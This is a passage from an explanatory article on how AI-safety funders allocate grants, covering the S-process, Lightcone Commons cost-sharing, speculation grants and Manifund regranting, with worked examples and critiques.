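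Ana and Ben then take turns. As Mowshowitz describes the procedure, each evaluator gives $1,000 at a time to the project whose next dollar is worth most on their own curves, counting all the money it has received so far from anyone. Ben gives his first $20,000 to Z, which lowers the value he puts on its next dollar to 6. He splits his other $20,000 between Y ($13,300) and Z ($6,700). Ana has meanwhile given $40,000 to X. On her own she would now turn to Y, but Y already has Ben's $13,300, so she values its next dollar at about 5.3 instead of 6. She gives X another $6,700 before she gives anything to Y. The table shows the result, rounded to the nearest $100.

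| Project | From Ana | From Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $57,800 | $0 | $57,800 |
| Y | $22,200 | $13,300 | $35,600 |
| Z | $0 | $26,700 | $26,700 |

Ana spends $4,400 more on X than she did alone. Ben's support for Y has therefore freed some of her money for X, which he considers worthless. The S-process doesn't prevent this kind of funging among evaluators, but they can see it before anyone has paid.

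### Why one enthusiast is enough

Project Z received $26,700 although Ana thought it worthless, and the system is designed to allow this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that excite everyone, and warns readers not to treat the grants as the group's average opinion. Mowshowitz advises applicants that "finding a champion" is mostly what matters.

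The S-process can fund projects that a majority vote would reject, and give nothing to one that the vote would fund. Suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each. Each has a favourite project that the other two consider worthless, and she thinks its marginal value per dollar falls from 10 to 5 over the first $100,000. All three also think a fourth project is mildly good, worth 4 per dollar for the first $100,000. Under the S-process, each evaluator spends everything on her favourite, since even the last dollar is worth 5 there and only 4 in the fourth project, which gets nothing. If the three voted on which projects deserved money, each favourite would lose two to one and the fourth project would win unanimously.

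Which result is better depends on why the evaluators disagree. If one of them knows a subject that the others don't, a vote would waste her knowledge. And if a few large successes account for most of the good that grants do, as the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also believed, a funder should want the projects that somebody rates at 10. But the enthusiast may be wrong, and adding evaluators makes it more likely that at least one will overrate a bad project. If each of twelve evaluators had a 5% chance of wrongly championing a project, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The evaluators should catch some of these mistakes in discussion.

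The rule also treats an evaluator who finds a project dull the same as one who thinks it dangerous, because both give it nothing. The one who thinks it dangerous can argue with colleagues and can publicly disown the grant, which the fund marks with an asterisk. In the 2025 list, Ovelle Bio, a company, has two asterisks beside its recommendation of $667,000. In the 2024 list, the Charter Cities Institute has two beside a recommendation of $119,000, which came entirely from evaluators on one of the round's three panels.

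### The averaged evaluator and the three tracks

Since 2024 the fund has included a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, to somewhat reduce the neglect of projects that many evaluators quite like. The software averages all the evaluators' curves and uses the result to allocate a budget, as it does with each person's curves. Because the units on each person's curves are arbitrary, it first weights them to give every evaluator equal influence. Otherwise someone who wrote 1,000 where others wrote 10 would dominate the average.

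In the three-evaluator example, the first dollar to an evaluator's favourite project is worth 10 to that evaluator and 0 to the other two, an average of about 3.3. The fourth project's first dollar averages 4, so an averaged evaluator with $100,000 would give all of it to that project, which the others left unfunded. Averaging also gives evaluators a reason to carefully assess applications they would never fund from their own budgets, because their curves for those applications now affect the average.

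The published lists show that in 2024 the $70,000 recommended for Pour Demain came entirely from the Synthetic Mean Recommender rather than any human evaluator's budget. In 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Synthetic Mean Recommender supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, received $1,607,000, nearly all from evaluators on one panel and none from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

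The fund calls these panels tracks and introduced them in the same year. The Main Track has six evaluators and a broad remit. The Freedom Track has three evaluators, who give more weight to preventing AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. The Fairness Track also has three, who look for ways AI could empower people who now have little power. Applicants can flag their projects for either specialised track, but evaluators in all three tracks may fund any eligible application.

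| Source of the recommendation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six evaluators) | $11.78m | $14.97m |
| Freedom Track (three) | $3.29m | $13.99m |
| Fairness Track (three) | $2.26m | $1.80m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69m | $3.58m |

The fund had expected the Freedom Track to distribute between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but the track's three evaluators were given almost as much to allocate as the six on the Main Track. Tallinn's curves determine how much each evaluator can spend, so he presumably came to trust those three with far more than he had planned. They didn't reserve the money for projects about freedom. Mowshowitz, who sat on the track in both 2024 and 2025, had asked in 2024 how much weight to give the theme, and was told to give it some but not to exclude everything else. In 2025 more than half of the round's money, $18.91 million, went to applications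 that had flagged neither freedom nor fairness. The tracks seem to have influenced who allocated the money more than they reserved it for particular subjects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the same three tracks for 2026 and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Unlike the tracks, these rounds divide money by subject, and each has its own applicants and specialist evaluators. The fund expects to distribute $2 million to $4 million in each round.

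### Lightcone Commons: sharing the bill among many funders

Which evaluator's budget pays for a project matters a great deal when there are many funders, but hardly at all when there is one dominant funder, because the money all comes from the same person. *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods* (Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, 2019), an experimental study, starts from the risk that donors facing several projects at once will fail to coordinate and distribute their money badly. Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to apply S-process methods to this problem.

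The platform is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative list of funders included Tallinn, with $10 million if others put in as much, and Moskovitz, with about $5 million. The rest were two anonymous donors, two funds and two smaller individual donors. Funders could join or leave at any time before the end.

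Participants enter a funding order instead of curves, listing where their money should go first, second and so on. An evaluator might put everything into one project until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar to a second project, then fund both until a third is as good. The order contains the same information as a set of marginal value functions read from the top down. Ana's order would be $40,000 to X, then two dollars to Y for each dollar to X. Funders can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and let them choose.

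Under Habryka's second principle, funders who back the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount that all of them support. Anyone who wants the project to receive more pays the rest. For example, if one funder has $2 million and another has $1 million, the first might back a project up to $90,000 and the second up to $150,000. They split the first $90,000 two to one, so the first funder pays $60,000 and the second pays $30,000. The second also pays the remaining $60,000, which brings its total to $90,000.

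The same rule applies when donors' budgets are very unequal. If a donor with a budget of $100,000 and Tallinn, with $10 million, both backed a $101,000 grant, the smaller donor would pay $1,000. Because funders share costs, each budget covers more than its owner expects. In the example above, the first funder was willing to pay $90,000 but paid only $60,000, leaving $30,000 for the next item in its order. Habryka therefore asks evaluators to rank far more projects than their own budgets could cover.

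Funders commit nothing until the end of a round, when each sees a final list of grants. If one funder changes its budget or order, all the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own list. If the funders keep responding to each other's changes without settling, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Once the amounts are locked, funders have two months to send the money, and anyone who doesn't may never take part again. A missed payment matters to the other funders as much as to the grantee, because they planned their own giving around that contribution.

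No funder or evaluator can veto a grant by someone else. Habryka hopes that people who disagree strongly about AI or politics will still share costs wherever their lists overlap, and a veto would give them a reason to fight. The platform's nonprofit may refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then pay the grantee directly.

An evaluator who directed $2 million would earn $40,000 at the full rate, paid from the platform's 5% fee. This gives evaluators a reason to explain their thinking and win funders' trust, but no financial reason to advise a funder to keep its money for a better year. Funders who employ their own evaluators can waive the evaluator's share.

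Delegation saves a funder a lot of time. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator can finish in two or three hours, after some introduction to the process. A funder who has to find an evaluator to trust needs about ten hours, and one who wants to pick the projects personally needs about fifty. Evaluators should expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at first, and 20 to 30 in each later round.

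Unlike the older process, Lightcone Commons has no tracks or compulsory meetings, does not require a speculation grant for entry, and gives no automatic extra weight to matching pledges. Evaluators can also ignore applications outside their field, which should suit specialists who would otherwise have to judge everything from nucleic acid screening to think tanks. But an unusual application might fall outside every evaluator's field, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund has traditionally had at least one person investigate each application. Lightcone's staff do read every application and rate it from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. One commenter asked whether those ratings would steer the money towards the staff's own preferences.

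### Can a funder gain by hiding its interest?

A funder can save money by leaving a project off its list if another funder wants the project enough to pay for it. In the example of the funders with $2 million and $1 million, if the larger one leaves the project off, the smaller one still wants the project to have $150,000, so it pays the full amount. The project loses nothing, and the larger funder saves $60,000. If the smaller funder hides its interest instead, the larger one pays $90,000 and stops, and the project loses the other $60,000, which only the smaller funder wanted to give.

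When both funders have the same limit, each is tempted to hold back and let the other pay, and the project may end up with nothing. Suppose that both back a project up to $90,000, and that each thinks this grant would do as much good as $150,000 spent on its other choices. The table shows each funder's gain after subtracting its share of the cost.

| | Smaller funder shows its interest | Smaller funder hides it |
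|---|---|---|
| **Larger funder shows its interest** | Larger gains $90,000, smaller $120,000 | Larger gains $60,000, smaller $150,000 |
| **Larger funder hides it** | Larger gains $150,000, smaller $60,000 | Neither gains anything |

Each funder does best by hiding if the other is honest, and by being honest if the other hides. On average, the larger funder does better by hiding if it thinks the smaller one is more than 1/2 likely to be honest. For the smaller funder, the threshold is 2/3, because honesty costs it only $30,000. Splitting costs by budget gives the largest funders the strongest reason to hold back, even though it seems fair.

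These sums assume that a funder places no value on the other's spending, but altruistic funders usually place some. When the larger funder avoids its $60,000 share, the smaller one has $60,000 less for other projects. If the larger funder considers those projects half as good as its own next choices, hiding gains it only $30,000 worth of good, and if it considers them equally good, it gains nothing. Hiding is therefore most tempting between funders who agree about one project and little else, and Habryka wants to encourage cooperation between such funders.

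A funder can also pay less by declaring a smaller budget. If the funder with $2 million declared only $1 million and gave away the rest elsewhere, the two funders would split the first $90,000 equally, and its share would fall from $60,000 to $45,000. It couldn't share the cost of the grants it made elsewhere, so this works best for a funder whose other grants nobody else would have helped fund.

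The platform's rules limit these tactics but don't eliminate them. Funders can simulate how the cost would be split, which helps them notice when a likely partner isn't contributing, but also when somebody else will pay for a project anyway. Because funders have the right to respond, a late withdrawal can't commit another funder to a larger share it never approved, though that funder may still have to choose between paying more and letting a good project shrink. Regular rounds help more, because other funders will be less willing to cover the cost for one that repeatedly drops out of shared grants.

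Evaluators in the original S-process face the same temptation. In the worked example, Ben could pretend that Y was worthless and give his whole $40,000 to Z. Ana would then give Y $26,700, as she did when she was alone. Z would gain $13,300, while Y would lose only $8,900, because Ana would move $4,400 back from X. On Ben's true curves, the extra money for Z is worth about 62,000 points and the loss to Y about 40,000, so he does better by lying. But his colleagues can see and question the curves he submits, and a funder who suspects him can cut his budget or leave him out of the next round.

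## How well has the S-process worked in practice?

S-process rounds have repeatedly distributed more money than their organisers expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its 2023 round would distribute $9 million to $21 million, and the total came to $21.29 million. It estimated $10 million to $20 million for 2025 and recommended $34.33 million. It estimated $14 million to $28 million for the main 2026 round, and Manifund reports recommendations of $63.13 million, in 115 grants to 114 organisations.

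Funders set their budgets only at the end of a round, after seeing how the evaluators would spend the money. When they exceed the estimate, they presumably like the evaluators' choices, but this isn't evidence that the grants achieve anything. In 2026 the total also exceeded the estimate because Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second funder and is paying $29.03 million. Tallinn's $34.10 million is almost exactly what the process recommended to him the year before, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

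Some of the recommended money may never be paid out. In 2025, $9.71 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

The forecasts for individual tracks were even further out than the forecasts for whole rounds.

| Source of the recommendation | Expected in 2025 | Recommended in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six evaluators) | $6m–12m | $14.97m | $10m–20m | $13.49m |
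| Freedom Track (three) | $2m–4m | $13.99m | $2m–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track (three) | $2m–4m | $1.80m | $2m–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | no estimate | $3.58m | no estimate | $10.40m |

Three people on the Freedom Track directed almost half of the 2026 money, an average of $10.4 million each, while the six on the Main Track averaged $2.2 million. The organisers had meant the Main Track to be the largest because of its broad remit. The published estimates were a poor guide to where the money was.

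### How much depends on who evaluates

In 2025, two groups of evaluators recommended very different amounts for the same applicants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the Main Track's recommended $46,000. A conflict of interest may explain part of that gap, since Nate Soares, the institute's president, sat on the Main Track and may have had to stand aside. But the gap was proportionally larger for PIBBSS, another research organisation, with $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. The Main Track favoured biosecurity more, recommending $754,000 for SecureBio and $1,423,000 for its SecureDNA project, compared with nothing and $77,000 from the Freedom Track.

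These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Evaluators take into account what a project has already received, so one track can give a project little because the other has already funded it. Still, when evaluators in both tracks strongly favoured a project, the tracks usually split the funding. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, received $477,000 from the Main Track and $441,000 from the Freedom Track.

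Of the 88 grants in 2025, 30 came entirely from the evaluators on one track. These were mostly small and totalled $4.5 million, or 13% of the money. About a third of the successful applications might therefore have received nothing with a different group of evaluators, but most of the money went to projects with broader support.

None of the three Main Track evaluators whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund named in 2024 was among the four it named in 2025, although two others that year were anonymous. The fund warns applicants that a group applying again will probably face different evaluators with different opinions (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). A laboratory's income from the fund can therefore fall by a million dollars without its work getting any worse, so it is risky to hire permanent staff on the basis of one good round.

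### What the evaluators complain about

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has now served in four rounds, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 (Mowshowitz, 2025). He particularly distrusted groups that wanted money to persuade other people to give money later. Billions of dollars already seemed available, and he suspected that these groups mainly wanted money and power. If he was right, a grant process that rewards persuasive applicants would attract more of them. But money for the field became scarce at the end of 2022, and fundraising then looked more useful.

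By 2024, however, Mowshowitz had many applications he wanted to fund and too little time to study them. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a 2026 round with more than 200 applications, even after an initial filter. He writes that nobody can keep track of that many at once, and that the process "was clearly breaking down". The fund asks evaluators for 30 hours of work, but Mowshowitz has always spent more, sometimes several times more.

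A Main Track evaluator from the same round published a much harsher account, *SFF is very suboptimal*, in the summer of 2026, before the funders had chosen their grants. He writes that the required tasks alone took far more than 30 hours. One task gave evaluators an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each from 0 to 4, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. He adds that evaluators who put in more time tend to get larger budgets, so anyone who wants influence has a reason to exceed the official hours.

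Staff of Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process for the fund, replied under the post. They agreed that evaluators had about 80 more proposals to skim than in 2025, but said the rest of the required work was unchanged and each evaluator had to form opinions on only 50. Fifty applications is still a lot for 30 hours. If meetings took nine to twelve hours, as they did in 2024, an evaluator would have about 22 to 25 minutes for each application, including time to draw a curve and write notes.

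The post also describes problems with the software, including lost edits, clumsy navigation and confusing names for applications, which its author believed an AI system had generated. The company replied that its staff had chosen the names by hand because so many organisations have similar ones. Its edit log showed one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text, all of which the company could restore. A fault that stopped evaluators from finishing the skimming task affected three proposals, and the company says it fixed this within a day of hearing about it. It rejected a suggestion that it never interviews users, but conceded that its software doesn't consistently meet a high standard. Mowshowitz found the 2026 tools better than the earlier ones and thought further large improvements would be easy.

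The post's more serious complaint is that several curves didn't express what the evaluators wanted, so the S-process couldn't carry it out. One experienced evaluator had drawn every curve so that additional money was worth nothing once an applicant had received $1.7 million. The software would then not have given any applicant more than that on the evaluator's behalf, however good the applicant was. When the author objected, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. A commenter who thought they might be this evaluator replied that the original limit made more sense in context, but endorsed the post as a whole.

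The author caught this error because a single cap across every application is easy to notice. A curve that falls slightly too fast would look normal but still shift money to other projects. He expected the worst errors in the settings for matching pledges, because the organisers explained these only at the end of the round and he suspected several evaluators had left them at their default values. The company's reply didn't address this point.

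Applicants also complain about the wait for decisions. The main round of 2026 closed to applications on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. A project that needs a year's money before it can hire anyone must wait that long, and its plans may change in the meantime. The company replied that speculation grants exist to move money sooner, and that it had approved more than $8 million of them in April and May.

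The post also calls the application form exceptionally long. Its author read no application in full, and says that evaluators often worked from AI summaries. The company fears that a shorter form would attract careless applications that would draw attention away from careful ones. One commenter, who was used to submitting applications of more than 100 pages to the US National Institutes of Health, found the fund's form easy by comparison. But if evaluators mostly read summaries, the extra pages take up applicants' time without giving evaluators much more information.

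### Does the fund remember its grantees?

A staff member at a foundation can follow a grantee for years, so she knows what it promised last time, which of its leaders has left and whether its last budget was realistic. The S-process gives nobody that job, and many evaluators are serving for the first time. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, an earlier piece by the same author, said that the fund had no institutional knowledge and started again each year with new people. A commenter called both statements exaggerated. Three to six evaluators usually return in a group of six to twelve, and the company's paid staff and the 30 to 40 people who approve speculation grants also stay on.

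The correction shows that somebody usually remembers an applicant, but not that the right evaluator will learn what that person knows. New evaluators don't automatically receive what professional grantmakers know about an organisation. The post also described the work as poorly divided. The company pointed out that evaluators could use the software to claim proposals for deeper investigation. This divides the work within a round, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for an organisation from one year to the next.

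Estimates of how much this harms the grants are mostly guesswork. *SFF is very suboptimal* says the fund's decisions probably achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget, and that the fund does substantial good compared with having no such fund. The estimate is based on earlier rounds, expectations for 2026 and reasoning about the process. Mowshowitz considers the specific criticisms valid but takes a more positive view overall. Neither source cites a study comparing the results of S-process grants with those of grants made by other methods, and the company's reply doesn't either.

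Such a study would be hard, because nobody can directly observe a small fall in the risk of extinction. Researchers could more easily test the process itself by giving the same applications to two sets of evaluators who can't see each other's work and measuring how far the grants differ. The tracks come close to this, but their evaluators share notes and respond to one another's spending.

### Who can stop a recommended grant?

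Survival and Flourishing Corp did not carry out some of the grant recommendations that evaluators made in 2026. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged this on 9 September and said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company holds itself responsible for the effects of the grants it helps to make, and may decline to handle one if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

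According to Manifund, the company doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. The first restriction is fairly narrow, but the second could cover a lot of campaigning, depending on who applies it. A blunt public warning that AI might kill everyone may look inflammatory to one reader and accurate to another. Tallinn's own priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and governments won't pass such laws unless somebody argues for them in public. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator, had already complained that new rules meant to limit the number of advocacy projects were confusing, wasted evaluators' time, left applicants uncertain and might exclude good grants.

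To help it decide, the company created an Advisory Organizations Panel of nine outside organisations and asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, and add comments. Evaluators first heard that the panel could approve or veto grants by vote. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) later described this as a miscommunication caused by confusion inside the company, for which Ashkie took responsibility. According to this account, the panel has no decision-making power or formal role in the S-process, and the company considers the panel's opinions before making its own decisions.

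The difference matters more to the panel's members, who do not have to answer for blocking anyone's grant, than to applicants, whose grants can still fail after an evaluator has championed them and a funder has agreed to pay. Letting a company refuse to handle a grant restores part of the veto that the S-process removed, and gives it to people the funders did not choose as evaluators.

Four members of the panel have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them are in the 2025 list of grantees, with recommendations of $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $919,000 for FAR AI and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. The company deliberately invited groups that it had worked with or recommended for funding. Active organisations are probably well placed to foresee how a campaign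 could go wrong, but they may compete for money with the applicants they review. The company usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its staff and the funders can see which organisation gave each opinion. This lets members speak freely, but it prevents evaluators from checking whether an objection came from an applicant's rival.

The company expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more disorder in the world, because more grants will then carry serious risks.

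A recommendation can also fall through after publication. On 3 October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who had received a recommendation of $258,000 the year before. The fund said that since the announcement it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant, but the funders will not pay the rest. The S-process has always allowed funders to decline to pay, but grantees now have reason to treat a published recommendation as provisional until the money arrives.

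### A standing foundation or competing evaluators?

Many of these problems come from how one organisation runs the S-process, and the posts' shared author thinks most of the fund's problems do. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* discusses whether a funder would do better to set up a foundation, give it a general direction and leave the details to its staff. It doesn't reach a verdict, and it includes answers from Oliver Habryka, who was then preparing Lightcone Commons.

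Foundation staff can make promises to grantees that S-process evaluators can't. They can offer a laboratory $2 million on condition that it publishes its safety tests, and the laboratory can expect the foundation to be there next year. An S-process evaluator can only say that she would like the tests published, and the laboratory has little reason to listen because it doesn't know whether she will return or how much money she will have if she does. Foundation staff can also consider sensitive projects in private and move quickly when they need to.

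They can also look for people to carry out a project that doesn't exist yet. Coefficient Giving did this in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start organisations from a list of ideas and offers those organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million as they grow. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who evaluates for three months and then returns to another job can't make this kind of offer. Another, who had tried to find projects to fund in reproductive genetics, reported that each grant took days or even months of work, much of it wasted if no funder had promised a budget in advance. People with individual budgets can do some of this work between rounds, but their budgets are often too small for biology, where one project may need several hundred thousand dollars.

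Habryka's main argument for competing evaluators is that the funder hears more criticism. A foundation's staff share a reputation, so they have a reason to appear united and keep quiet about one another's mistakes, which he calls a "mutual reputation protection alliance". Evaluators with different views of the world have no such reason, and they criticise one another's recommendations where the funder can read them. A busy investor who knows little about AI research may learn more from two experts arguing than from one polished recommendation.

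The post questions whether competition produces honest advice. Evaluators who depend on the funder for their next budget will be tempted to recommend what the funder already likes, and they know their rivals face the same temptation. They must also spend time making their reasoning easy for the funder to follow instead of looking for better grants. Habryka replied that foundation staff also lose plenty of time to internal bureaucracy. His argument seems stronger for a funder who reads the evaluators' disagreements. A funder who looks only at the final list would get little of the benefit, and the evaluators would still compete to please them.

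He also thinks an S-process could build better institutional knowledge than Coefficient has, though he admits this is unproven. In *Lightcone Commons*, he says the platform will let evaluators stay on from round to round and update an existing list instead of starting again. In later rounds, they will also be able to read what earlier evaluators wrote about an applicant. This should help the platform retain knowledge, but it won't by itself let evaluators commit a funder to anything next year, because funders can leave at any time.

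### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and published a report on the results by mid-November 2026. It had expected to distribute about $45 million, up from the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka forecast in July. Manifold Markets, a play-money betting site that the Long-Term Future Fund had supported in 2022, announced on 1 November that Lightcone Commons' funders had jointly decided to give it $275,000.

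That announcement came ten weeks after applications closed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year took 23 weeks. Lightcone Commons hopes to run a round every month. Speed alone is a weak test, since a process can also be quick because nobody looks closely, but a shorter wait could decide whether a small project keeps its staff.

At the full rate of 2%, a $45 million round would pay the platform's evaluators $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen Manifund lists. Discounts for large funders will lower these amounts, but the prospect of such sums could still persuade a good evaluator to work many more hours than a conventional part-time role would justify.

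Lightcone Commons is not a fully independent second chance for applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Scott Alexander, Soares and Mowshowitz have all evaluated for SFF and are now evaluators on Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both. An applicant who failed to convince them in one process may face them again in the other.

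## How do small and urgent projects get money between funding rounds?

A researcher who needs $25,000 by next month can't wait for an annual funding round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says an S-process round takes six to eight months and pays out only at the end. Small grants are also less efficient for large foundations, because checking a recipient costs about as much for a small grant as for a large one. If the check takes $2,000 of staff time, that is 8% of a $25,000 grant but 0.2% of a $1 million one.

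Grantmakers' time is scarcer than you would guess from their wages. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to $566 million. If 45 people had directed that money, each would have moved about $12.6 million, or $50,000 every working day. Anyone who spent more than half a day on a $25,000 grant would have fallen behind that pace. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving handed its grant programme for people changing careers to a specialist, BlueDot Impact, in September 2026, along with money to support it.

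Some pooled funds, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor, have specialised in small grants. Most other schemes save time by letting one person decide.

### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives about 40 people their own budgets, from which they can approve grants without a committee. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses these "speculators", as SFF calls them, and they may stay anonymous. SFF puts the typical budget at $400,000 and the average at around $500,000. The budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began.

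An applicant for a speculation grant fills in the full application for the next S-process round. Any speculator can approve the request, in principle within a week, and is expected to tell the other speculators. The grant comes out of that speculator's budget, and most recipients have Tallinn's money within a month of approval. The evaluators then assess the project in the round. If the total award set in the round is larger than the speculation grant, the fund pays the difference. Otherwise it pays nothing more.

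Suppose a speculator approves $20,000 for a small laboratory in March, and the round awards it $100,000 in September. The laboratory then receives the other $80,000, so its total is the same as without the speculation grant, but it could start work six months earlier. If the round awards only $12,000, the laboratory keeps the $20,000 and receives nothing more. Tallinn has then paid $8,000 more than the evaluators recommended, and the fund doesn't deduct the difference from later awards. In 2025 these excess payments totaled $590,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, compared with $34.33 million recommended in the round. The speculators therefore rarely paid much more than the evaluators would have, though both groups could have misjudged the same projects.

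Speculators also decide who gets into the round. Over 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had a speculation grant. More than 200 applications reached the evaluators in 2026, so the speculators probably approved around 200 grants for that round.

### How the next round rewards a speculator

The evaluators' curves also determine how much budget each speculator gets back. The software uses them to value every speculation grant on a scale where the best dollar of the whole round is worth $1, so no grant can be worth more than it cost. Tallinn then chooses a total sum for refilling the budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to those values:

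refill = value of the grant × (total refill ÷ total value of all speculation grants)

Suppose the speculators have granted $10 million, the evaluators value those grants at $8 million, and Tallinn sets the total refill at $12 million. Speculators then receive $1.50 of new budget for each dollar of value. A speculator whose $20,000 grant was valued at $16,000 gets back $24,000 and can give away $4,000 more than before. Another, whose $20,000 grant was valued at $6,000, gets back $9,000 and can give away $11,000 less. Speculators never own this money, so they gain or lose only influence. The programme's total budget grows by $2 million.

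Some speculators, including Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, have also been evaluators. When a speculator sits on the round's panel, the software leaves out that person's curves when it values their speculation grants. This stops speculators from rating their own grants, but a friend on the panel can still rate them generously.

A subtler weakness of the refill rule is that it measures how much the evaluators like a project, not how much the early money helped. A speculator can do well by backing a famous laboratory that the round was certain to fund, even if it already had plenty of money. A grant that stops an unknown researcher from giving up may do much more good but earn the speculator less. Speculators are still free to make such grants, but they will then have a smaller budget next year.

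The arrangement also depends on the fund letting speculators use their discretion. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the programme, told Chen in a recorded conversation that the fund blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations in 2026. He said that about 25 organisations had been expecting the money, and guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He said this was what pushed him to build an alternative.

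### Direct grantors at Lightcone Commons

Habryka had already tried a faster process in 2023, when Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation he runs, held a $5 million round called Lightspeed Grants. The application was meant to take one or two hours, and applicants who explained why they were in a hurry could ask for an answer within 14 days. Speculators paid for these urgent grants from their existing budgets, and the round's evaluators judged the grants afterwards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for that year marks Lightspeed awards that speculation grants had already covered.

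*Lightcone Commons* describes a similar role, the direct grantor, with a simpler repayment rule. The first dollars that the next round allocates to a project go back into the budget of the grantor who funded it early. In the small laboratory example, an award of $100,000 would return the full $20,000 advance to the grantor and send $80,000 to the laboratory. An award of $12,000 would go entirely to the grantor, leaving the grantor $8,000 short. A grantor therefore breaks even if the award is at least as large as the advance, but receives nothing extra for a larger award. The funder can choose to give further rewards, such as larger budgets for grantors with excellent records and partial repayment for those whose projects narrowly missed an award.

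Each funder invites its own direct grantors and decides how closely to check them. It can review every grant itself, have Lightcone's staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out immediately. If the money goes out immediately, nobody can catch a mistake before payment, such as a single over-optimistic grantor funding something harmful.

Habryka expected direct grants to be limited in the first round, but he eventually wants most of the successful applicants to get some money within one or two weeks of applying. Direct grants will matter less if the platform can run monthly rounds, which he expects would cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks.

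### Regranting on Manifund

Manifund has given individuals, called regrantors, budgets for AI safety grants every year since 2023, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. Most regrantors are researchers or other people working in the field. They can fund proposals on Manifund's website, where anyone can post or donate, or approach people who haven't asked for money. Manifund decides whether to give them another budget, whereas speculators wait for a later round to confirm their choices.

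Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everybody knows of a few good projects that others have missed. In October 2023 one regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $7,200 so that Rob Long could spend five weeks studying AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded the research group Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

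By July 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Grants in the latest yearly cycle ranged from $50 to $200,000. One grant of $502 went towards bringing someone from China to a conference. Regrantors fund established groups as well as obscure projects. Five of them gave a combined $365,000, or 18% of the money in that cycle, to Forethought, an established research group.

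Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,200 in 2023, its first research funding. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if its grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the programme had ever spent. Because this calculation measures success by what another funder later paid, it is good evidence that regrantors can spot what Coefficient will want to fund, but weak evidence about whether their grants reduce AI risk. Manifund also based it on the most successful of hundreds of grants. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* makes a more modest case for Manifund, arguing that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, but that the grant let it start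 several months sooner.

One of those four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland. Richardson considers such personal knowledge the strength of regranting, since a donor can know that Hubinger is an expert but not what he has learned about the people he has worked with. The objection is that a regrantor will find it hard to separate that knowledge from loyalty, and strangers with equally good ideas have no mentor to vouch for them. Manifund's main safeguard is to publish every regrant, usually with the regrantor's reasons and sometimes with a note on conflicts of interest. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, she disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects. Outsiders can then complain, but usually after the regrantor has decided.

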